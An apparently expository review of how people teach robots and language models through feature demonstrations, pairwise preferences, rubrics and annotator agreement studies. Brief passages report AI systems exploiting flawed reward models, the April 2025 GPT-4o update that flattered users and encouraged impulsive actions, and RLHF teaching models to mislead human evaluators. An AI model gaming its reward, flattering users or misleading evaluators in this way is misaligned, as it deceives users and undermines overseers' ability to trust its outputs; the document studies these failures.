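Because the pandemic ruled out a laboratory user study, 12 people taught a simulated arm by dragging it with a cursor. All had a technical background, and 11 were men. After practicing, each gave ten traces for each of three features. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The gap between novices and expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but Bobu and colleagues rightly don't treat the two as equal. Several participants said they knew what to show the robot but found it hard to do with a mouse.

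One imperfect feature was still useful. When the researchers added a novice's feature to the two the robot already had, the resulting reward was more accurate than the one learned from demonstrations, even though the demonstrations came from an expert moving the real arm.

When the whole reward was built from novices' features, the advantage was no longer reliable. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the simulator and the rival method's better data, and they expect clearer benefits with a physical arm. They may be right, but errors in several features can also add up, and the last stage of learning can't correct them because it only changes how much weight each feature gets.

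The participants also knew which feature to teach, because the researchers had described it to them. An owner who has just pushed the arm away must first work out what bothered her. Some features may be too abstract to teach this way. Bobu and colleagues cite comfort as an example, since it isn't obvious where a trace for it should start.

### Asking which feature decided the choice

Guiding a robot arm takes effort, and choosing between two finished movements is often easier. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two simulated drives, asked which was better, and then asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their preference.

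Their model treats the second answer as evidence about the weights. The chance that someone names a feature rises with the product of its weight and the difference between the two drives on that feature. If a person names speed when the drives differ only slightly in it, speed must matter a lot to them. A simulated learner that asked both questions found the true weights faster than one that asked only for the choice.

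Surprisingly, in a pilot with a few real users, people seemed to choose the drive with the higher reward more reliably when they were also asked the feature question. Basu and colleagues estimated a reliability coefficient of 1.6 for choices alone and 5.65 for choices with the feature question. If two drives differ in reward by 0.5, people would pick the better one 69% of the time without the feature question and 94% of the time with it. Thinking about reasons may have helped people choose more reliably, and most of the users thought it did. But the algorithm also selected pairs that differed on very few features, so those choices may simply have been easier. In a later laboratory study, people preferred the car that had learned from both questions.

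### Learning from what people leave out

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) went further by asking people to compare the features of two examples as well as the examples themselves, and by drawing conclusions from the features people did not mention. The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where it refers to what a speaker conveys without saying it.

The comparisons enter training through a joint loss:

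loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole examples + β × loss on features

Both parts use the Bradley–Terry penalty, and β sets the balance. A value of 0.5 worked best in their experiments.

Suppose a mushroom forager prefers mushroom A to mushroom B overall, and also prefers its color and smell. The reward model gives the forager's choice a probability of 0.8 on color but only 0.3 on smell. If the reward is the sum of those two parts, the model gives A a probability of 0.63 overall. The penalties are then 0.46 for the overall choice, 0.22 for color, and 1.20 for smell. With β at 0.5, the joint loss is 0.94. The model looks roughly right when judged only on the overall choice, but the feature answers show that it favors the wrong mushroom on smell.

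The second idea creates new training pairs without asking anyone another question. Peng and colleagues describe each example as a list of numbers. Say the first number is a mushroom's poison content and the second is its height:

| Pair | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| What the person saw | ⟨0, 1⟩ | ⟨10, 2⟩ |
| After swapping the heights | ⟨0, 2⟩ | ⟨10, 1⟩ |

The person picks the first mushroom and says poison was the reason. They didn't mention height, so the algorithm swaps the two mushrooms' heights and keeps the preference. A reward model that favors short mushrooms fits the original pair but gets the swapped pair wrong, so the swap rules out one false explanation that the choice alone would leave open. If there are six features and the person mentions two, the other four can be swapped in 15 combinations, so one answer can yield up to 15 extra pairs.

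When people forget to mention a feature they care about, the harm depends on how much that feature matters to them. If the forager also mildly prefers short mushrooms, the label on the swapped pair is still correct, because poison outweighs height either way. But fitting the two pairs together pushes the weight on height toward zero, which erases the mild preference. If the unmentioned features together outweigh the one the person named, the label is false.

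Swapping also requires features that can be separated cleanly from the rest of the example. It is easy to exchange two heights in a table, but exchanging the warning signs between the two paracetamol answers would mean rewriting both. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that text poses this difficulty.

### Mushrooms, flights and 36 participants

Peng and colleagues' mushrooms had six features (texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each. The researchers wrote reward functions that depended on all six features, three of them or only one. In all three cases, using simulated answers, the full method learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than pairwise preferences alone. Its advantage was largest when few features mattered, as one would expect, since there were then more irrelevant features to rule out. Feature comparisons and swaps each helped separately.

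The flight-booking task used real descriptions from an earlier project, in which people put randomly generated preferences into words. The preferences covered eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. One person wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 turn 20 such descriptions into lists of relevant features. The full method again needed fewer examples than pairwise preferences, even though some descriptions were messy.

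The researchers recruited 36 people online for the live study and put 12 in each of three groups. Everyone answered 30 questions about mushrooms. The first group only chose between mushrooms. The second also compared every feature, and the third described in words which features mattered. The rewards learned from their answers showed the same pattern as in the simulations.

| Compared with choosing only | Time | Frustration |
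|---|---|---|
| Comparing every feature | longer (p = 0.03) | higher (p = 0.01) |
| Describing which features mattered | no significant difference (p = 0.41) | no significant difference (p = 0.19) |

The study is much too small to show that people can give reasons in their own words without extra effort. With 12 people in each group, a test like this one has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of around one standard deviation, which is large, and would miss an increase half that size about two times in three. The set-up is also puzzling, because Peng and colleagues describe the third group's task as a description in addition to the feature comparisons. Unless the description let people skip the features they hadn't mentioned, this group did the most work, and its low frustration may be partly due to who happened to be in it.

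A more serious limitation is that participants did not express their own preferences. The researchers gave them the reward functions and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was. Someone working from a formula knows exactly which features matter and can say so quickly, but people judging by their own taste may not know which features matter to them.

The method also assumes that the reward is a sum with a separate term for each feature. This fails whenever how much one feature matters depends on another. For example, keeping away from the laptop matters a lot when the cup is full and hardly at all when it is empty, and no pair of separate terms can express that. Peng and colleagues add the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball without caring about the size, color or bounce of balls in general.

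### Corrections in ordinary language

Since 2025, language models have done part of the teaching. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a person pushes the robot and says something about why, and a language model identifies which features the remark is about. This cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with using pushes alone or combining pushes and remarks by simple rules. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to mark which parts of the robot's surroundings are relevant to an instruction, so that the rest can be left out of the reward.

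*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also uses the example of the coffee and the laptop. When the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", GPT-4o makes up to three kinds of edit to the robot's list of features. It adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens that to all electronic devices, and removes an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature. The broadening step goes beyond feature traces, which would teach the robot about the laptop but not the phone beside it.

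The researchers tested the system on seven simple navigation problems requiring different combinations of edits, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behavior to 1 for the best. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that used GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list in a single step scored between 0.64 and 0.99. Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated the full system better at understanding their intent than either of two more limited systems, though the researchers had set the goal of their corrections.

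Relying on a language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, but fails for personal or unusual ones. A feature trace doesn't depend on what most people want. The system also ignores how much a feature matters, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" would not change the feature's weight.

The robot can also name the feature itself. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the observation that people keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. If the distance to the laptop varies widely from one demonstration to the next, the person either doesn't care about it or wasn't paying attention to it. The robot then says it is uncertain about that distance and asks for new demonstrations.

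Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed people its current behavior. The gain from naming the feature is small, and the setting was favorable, because the robot always named the right feature and the analysis gave the guided demonstrations a special weighting.

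*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), by the same researchers, applies the idea to pairwise preferences. The robot picks pairs of movements that differ on the feature it is unsure about, and the person sees a note to concentrate on that feature. In a study with 12 participants, both the choice of pairs and the note led to more accurate rewards, and the combination did best. The note also made the task feel less demanding. This time verdicts took less physical effort than physical teaching. People reported far less effort than an earlier group that had moved the arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7), though the difference in overall workload was not significant.

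Yet the participants did not clearly prefer having the note. One said they "liked balancing" the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority the named feature should get over the others. The simulations support these concerns. When the earlier teaching had neglected only one feature, the notes helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. An answer based only on the distance to the person at the desk doesn't show how far out of its way the robot should go to keep that distance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction again once the robot has learned the neglected feature.

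Nearly all of this recent work comes from Bobu's group at MIT. The user studies are small and involve a handful of features on a tabletop. The work is good evidence that naming a feature can make a few demonstrations or choices more informative, but it has not yet shown that ordinary users can supply the right features for a task that they, rather than the researchers, have defined.

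## Choosing between pairs of chatbot answers

A robot arm's path has only a few features that matter, so a person can concentrate on one of them. A chatbot's answer has far more. The developers who first trained language models on human feedback mostly asked people which answer was better, rather than trying to list those features.

### From video clips to InstructGPT

Preference training took its modern form before it was used on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behavior that people can recognize but can't easily demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, declared a tie or clicked "can't tell". Each choice took three to five seconds on average. The researchers trained the reward model on these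 choices using the Bradley–Terry rule. They assumed a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is large.

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

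These verdicts already depended on concepts. Contractors judging the one-legged robot had instructions to consider movement to the right first and use height as the tiebreaker. For another robot, the first priority was standing upright. Apparently because of this instruction, human feedback on that task worked better than automatic feedback calculated from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues did not report how often the contractors agreed with one another.

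OpenAI applied the method to a broad range of writing tasks with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had screened for their ability to spot harmful outputs and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons and is much faster than judging each pair separately.

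The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not been screened and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. To test generalization, the researchers trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the contractors. The models predicted the remaining contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose choices they had learned from, so most of what they learned was not specific to particular people. The final product succeeded by its own measure, as contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

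OpenAI had contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same two answers could get opposite verdicts at the two stages. The team also tried asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected class, and used the replies to evaluate the models.

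### What a comparison costs

Comparing two long answers takes more work than comparing two clips. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an annotator spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months. At that pace, they would have made about 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total, for between $8,000 and $82,000. Some of the annotators were researchers on the project who worked without extra pay, so a company that had to hire all its annotators would probably spend more. Language models, given the human labels as examples, then helped extend the collection to 26 million pairs.

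Expert judgments cost much more. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) offered specialists $250 an hour to judge answers to questions about images, some of which required college-level knowledge of subjects such as medicine. At that rate, a five-minute judgment costs about $21, and three independent judgments cost about $62.

### How often judges agree

Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than contractors do. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people with at least a master's degree compared long research reports written by AI systems, and three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.428. If chance agreement is 50%, the InstructGPT contractors' 72.6% corresponds to a kappa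 of about 0.45.

The comparison is rough because the tasks were so different. Lv and colleagues also deliberately made their task harder by discarding weak reports and keeping the two best for each question. Agreement was highest for law and regulation (a kappa of 0.503) and lowest for the arts (0.348).

The highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting these verdicts is probably above 71.4%, the figure Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper bound. The label for each pair is the majority vote of three experts, and a model can match the majority more often than individual experts match each other. If all pairs are equally hard and each expert picks the more popular report 83% of the time, two experts agree about 71% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular report matches the majority about 92% of the time. The limit would be as low as 71.4% only if the experts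 were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest. The true limit is probably between these two figures.

Some published agreement figures look much better because developers calculate them after removing disagreements. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators usually judged each pair on a six-step scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better". Their raw agreement was 0.489, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. This filtering is a sensible way to get cleaner training data, but 0.489 is the better measure of whether people agree about chatbot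 answers, because the other two figures cover only the judgments that were kept.

### Concepts in the instructions

Better instructions can also raise agreement. In pilot rounds for *Multimodal RewardBench*, annotators sometimes marked an answer as wrong over details that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and explained what those meant for vision, reasoning and knowledge. The share of answers on which all annotators agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75. For comparisons between two answers, the share without disagreement rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

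The verdicts became more consistent because the researchers had told people which properties should count. This was not a controlled experiment, so practice may also have helped. Annotators can also agree more because they have all stopped reporting a type of error, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the judgments improved.

Liu and colleagues tested whether such guidance improves the resulting reward model. In one condition, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also saw a description of the task, the qualities a good answer should have and a guideline for judging that pair, all drafted by language models. In the last, they followed a full protocol and used search engines and language models to check facts and code.

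| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new human labels | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Plus stated qualities and guidelines | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Plus the full protocol and tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each condition used a different subset of the data, and this alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. The first gain is therefore too small to mean much, and the extra 0.7 points from stated qualities are only suggestive. The full protocol clearly helped, but it combined more detailed rules with better tools for finding out what was true. The two are hard to separate because knowing that correctness matters doesn't help people judge a program if they can't tell whether it works.

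### Ratings and preferences on the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* more directly compares scoring named attributes with choosing a winner. Annotators first rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which answer they preferred, how strongly and why. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the different kinds of label and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer.

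| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The weighting multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry penalty by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the annotator called the winner slightly better, better or much better. In the paracetamol example, the penalty for the physician's choice of answer A was 0.37. If she had called A much better, the penalty would have been 1.11, and the pair would have had three times the influence on training.

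Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and preferences work about equally well when the training uses all the information in them. This is weaker evidence about teaching concepts than it seems, because a helpfulness rating is also a verdict, given to one answer at a time. Training on that rating alone worked at least as well as adding ratings for four named attributes. The gaps of about half a point could easily be chance on a test of this size. The same people also gave both the ratings and the preferences, ratings first, so the two weren't independent. The difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference.

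Preferences captured some distinctions that the ratings missed. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. This may be why training on the ratings first and the preferences second gave the best result in the table. A further adjustment raised that result to 94.1.

The written reasons were less useful. Wang and colleagues trained another kind of model to read both answers and write which was better. It scored 90.0 when it learned to produce only the choice and 88.1 when it also learned to produce the annotators' reasons. They suspect that the model inferred the reasons better than the annotators had explained them. Peng and colleagues' mushroom study found the opposite, but it used people's reasons to rule out wrong explanations of a choice, whereas this model only learned to imitate them. Wang and colleagues'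 annotators also wrote their reasons in free form and for only about 6,600 pairs, so a more structured set might help.

RewardBench has since lost much of its value as a test. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, call it "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, partly because top scores had passed 95%. It also had flaws that a model could exploit. In the mathematics questions, for example, the better answers put the result in a box and the worse ones put it after a heading, so a model could choose correctly without checking the mathematics. Their dataset has 40,476 pairs from more than 6,400 annotators, including people with science degrees, programming experience or fluency in particular languages. Its weighted kappa of 0.890 was also calculated after filtering.

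Newer tests show a weakness in the *HelpSteer2-Preference* reward model that its RewardBench score did not reveal. Liu and colleagues ran it on RM-Bench, which includes pairs where the worse answer has the more attractive style. It chose correctly in only 47.8% of these, slightly worse than guessing. Their best model trained on the curated data scored 86.5%, though it also learned only from pairwise choices. Verdicts can evidently train a reward model to pick the better answer even when its style is less attractive, if the pairs are varied and well checked.

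### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model's weaknesses matter more once another model trains against it. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model learned that losing a point was bad but not that scoring one was good, so the agent sometimes settled into endless volleys. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this because people could judge the strange behavior once it appeared.

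Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human verdicts throughout training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized answers to score well on one of them, and had the large model score the results. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

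They described the large model's score with simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from what the original model would write. One way to optimize is to draw n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. The curve is then:

large model's score = d × (α − β × d), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the curve is:

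large model's score = d × (α − β × log d)

In both, α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors undo the improvement. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of about 150 answers gives d = 2 and a score of 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, which is the peak. Keeping the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and lowers the score to 0.75, because the extra search mostly finds answers that the small reward model overrates.

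Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which InstructGPT also used, had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, and did not produce better answers for the same amount of movement. The "true" score in these experiments came from a large model, so the curves may not apply exactly to human judges. That model's choices were treated as correct by definition, so the experiments also left out errors in human judgment.

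Errors of that kind appeared on a large scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

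The checks before release also relied heavily on verdicts. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it in a limited test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy specifically, and the company said it would add some that did. This meant using concept supervision for a problem that hadn't shown up in overall ratings. The explanation is OpenAI's own, and since several changes went out together, outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

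Preference training can also make a model's wrong answers harder for human evaluators to spot, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

### Recovering concepts from verdicts

Developers who already have thousands of verdicts can try to work out afterward what the judges were responding to. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) call their method *Inverse Constitutional AI*, because it starts with preferences and ends with written principles:

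1. A language model reads pairs of answers with the human choices and proposes principles that might explain them.
2. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and notes which answer it favors, if either.
4. The principles that match the human choices most often become a short constitution.

To test the constitution, the researchers had a language model use it to reproduce the choices. In one experiment, they reversed the preferences in an existing dataset. The model then did worse than chance without the constitution and better than chance with it, so the constitution had captured preferences that the model did not follow by default. The researchers also derived separate constitutions for individual users and groups, because an overall average can hide their preferences.

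Findeis and colleagues caution, though, that different constitutions can fit the same data equally well, just as different reward functions can. The method also depends on a language model both to generate the principles and to interpret them, so it may miss a reason that the model wouldn't produce.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) take a more statistical approach in *What's In My Human Feedback?* They turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a small number of active features, then finds recurring differences between answers. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how strongly it predicts people's choices. The features come from the answers alone, so the method can also show what a dataset can measure. If no pair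 differs in politeness, for example, the choices can't be used to tell whether people care about it.

Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what ordinary reward models could predict about people's preferences. These preferences varied a great deal with the setting. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets disliked them. On LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, voters tended to reject refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find harmful examples and reverse their labels. They report a 37% gain in safety after training on the corrected data, with no loss in general performance.

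That is stronger evidence than a good prediction, because changing the labels the feature picked out changed what a model learned. But it doesn't show why people voted as they did. A visitor who votes against a refusal may want the toxic answer, or may just be annoyed at getting no answer.

Lv and colleagues use old verdicts to train a language model to write criteria for new questions. The model reads a question and writes a weighted rubric, which a grader uses to score two reports. During training, the model receives a reward of +1 if the report that the experts preferred scores higher and −1 otherwise. Smaller rewards and penalties keep the rubric coherent and correctly formatted.

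On new questions, the trained model's rubrics picked the experts' favorite 65.7% of the time, compared with 58.5% for rubrics from the same model without this training and 60.8% for those from GPT-5, a much stronger model. A general rubric that people had written for all research reports did no better than guessing, at 48.8%. The learned rubrics also worked better than GPT-5's as rewards for training a system that writes reports. That system scored 49.3 on a standard test with the learned rubrics and 43.4 with GPT-5's, although language models did the scoring.

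The 65.7% has a margin of error of around four percentage points, because the set of new questions contained about 565 pairs. Lv and colleagues did not compare the rubrics with an ordinary reward model trained on the same verdicts, so it is unclear whether putting the criteria into words reduces accuracy. They checked whether the total score picked the right report but did not audit each criterion. A rubric could therefore do well on the test with the wrong criteria.

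## Lawyers who graded by rubric and by comparison

Studies of rubrics and studies of comparisons usually involve different people and different answers, so it is hard to tell which method works better. In *JudgmentBench*, researchers at Stanford, the data-labeling company Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey had one pool of lawyers use both methods on the same 30 tasks. The lawyers' comparisons put the answers in the intended order far better than their rubric scores did.

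### Thirty tasks at three levels of quality

The tasks come from a private collection that Harvey built to resemble the work of large law firms. One task is to write an indemnification clause that is more favorable to the client, and another is to write questions for potential jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. Some criteria subtract points for faults such as invented material.

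To test the two methods, the researchers needed to know which answer was better without relying on either one. So they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels (excellent, good and intermediate), using a prompt that named six qualities, such as precision and analytical depth, and set all six to the same level. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic. The model wrote 50 versions of each answer at each level.

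The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. They received the tasks in random order and switched methods after each one. On a rubric task, a lawyer scored one answer from each level. On a comparison task, the lawyer chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The same group of lawyers used both methods, but no lawyer used both on the same task, so each answer had different judges under each method. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

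| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred the higher-level answer or gave it more points, with tied scores counting as half. Random guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

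### Why one gap looks so much larger

The two measures differ because the rank correlation pools many lawyers' judgments and the win rate doesn't. With three levels, the formula for one task is:

rank correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4

The right order gives 1, swapping two neighboring levels gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. The researchers worked out one order per task from everyone's judgments and averaged the results over the 30 tasks.

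About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of picking the higher-level answer, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority will pick it only about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens a gap of 13 percentage points to almost 30. The gap in the actual pooled results was even wider, with comparisons putting the excellent level above the intermediate one on 97% of tasks and average rubric scores doing so on 57%.

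The correlation of 0.908 therefore describes well how a crowd of lawyers performs, which matters for ranking AI systems. For someone who plans to ask one lawyer about one pair of answers, the win rate is more relevant: that lawyer will pick the intended answer about two times in three.

Pooling the lawyers' judgments cancels only the errors that differ from lawyer to lawyer. If a rubric rewards the wrong things, the average of a thousand scores will still be wrong. Adding more comparisons also won't remove a bias that the lawyers share.

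### The part that length plays

The answers written to be better were also longer. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did.

To find out how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons. The lawyers saw pairs from the original study again, with the excellent answer unchanged and a new version of the weaker one. The new version was longer than the excellent answer by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the new target was 1,400. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

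The researchers split the original advantage into a part for length (L) and a part for everything else (Q):

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L

This makes L half of the 26.6-point drop, or 13.3 points, and Q 7.0 points. Length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The calculation assumes that being longer helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurt it, and that rewriting the weaker answer changed only its length. The second assumption is doubtful, since a model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 may add useful analysis as well as padding. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 94%.

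Favoring longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out. But the same model implies a win rate of 57.0% for answers of equal length, which isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they cover different pairs and different lawyers, and the researchers didn't adjust the rubric scores for length. Still, they suggest that comparisons could have a much smaller advantage where better answers aren't also longer.

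The results by years of experience also complicate the claim that comparisons capture expertise that is hard to put into words. If that were the main reason comparisons worked, the most experienced lawyers should have benefited most. Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience had a win rate of only 55.7% with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics, whereas those with four to seven years reached 74.3% and 55.5%. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so this could be chance. The senior lawyers may also have been less impressed by length, or may have had a different idea of quality from the one in the prompt.

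### Did the lawyers agree?

A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. This adds little information beyond the win rate, because the majority nearly always favored the higher level. Two lawyers chosen at random agreed 55.3% of the time, almost exactly the 55.7% expected if each independently favored the higher level at the overall rate.

These figures understate how well the lawyers might agree on a particular pair, since they usually saw different versions of the answers. In 206 cases, more than one lawyer scored the same answer with a rubric, and their scores had moderate reliability (0.442). Only three comparisons overlapped in this way, so the study doesn't establish which method lawyers apply more consistently.

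### Where the rubrics lost the order

Answers from two different levels received the same number of points in about three quarters of the criterion comparisons. With 12 criteria, about three would therefore determine which answer ranked higher. Even those were only slightly informative, since excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%. Some of these differences must come from the lawyers, because the analysis paired answers that different people had scored.

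One possible explanation is the content of the criteria. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 80% of those criteria matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness. Suppose one criterion is that a memo identifies a filing deadline. A memo that mentions the deadline in passing gets the same point as one that explains what happens if the client misses it, but a lawyer comparing the two memos can give credit for the explanation.

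Language models had similar trouble with the rubrics. The researchers tested eight as graders, and all eight recovered the intended order better with comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 0.890 with comparisons and 0.465 with rubrics. For GPT-5.4, the penalties were a large part of the problem:

| GPT-5.4's average points | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| For desired criteria | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
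| For faults | −1.9 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The better answers earned more points but also lost more, perhaps because a longer answer contains more to criticize. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the penalties made little difference to the lawyers' scores, so they do not explain the human result.

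### From prompted quality to real exams

In *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers, and that the prompts raised or lowered every quality of an answer together. Real answers are more mixed, since one student may spot an issue that another misses but argue it badly. A rubric is well suited to recording that difference.

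The researchers did try mixed answers, such as ones with excellent precision and intermediate depth. GPT-5.4 graded 1,500 pairs involving such answers. Win rates were 0.58 for comparisons and 0.45 for rubrics, a gap similar to the one for ordinary answers at neighboring levels. But no lawyers judged the mixed answers, so the result addresses the objection only for one automated grader.

Rubrics have done better in studies of student exams. Nagl describes a German mock exam in which the spread between graders was 2.94 points with a scoring scheme and 5.25 without one. On four final exams at US law schools, GPT-5's scores correlated with the professor's grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it used the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had no rubric. Adding pairwise comparison to the rubric did not improve the results. The rubric had an advantage in that study because the professor who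 wrote it also gave the grades used as the target, much as the prompted levels may have favored comparisons through length.

Grading with a detailed rubric can still miss the most serious errors. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, a language model graded three model-written judgments using an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

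### When comparisons stop being cheaper

Comparisons took about 40% as long as rubric scores, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. At the median times, the costs for n answers are:

scoring each answer = 4.73 × n minutes

comparing every pair = 1.92 × n × (n − 1) / 2 minutes

The two are equal when n is about 5.9.

| Answers | Scoring each one | Comparing every pair |
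|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 28 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 10 | 47 minutes | 86 minutes |
| 20 | 95 minutes | 365 minutes |

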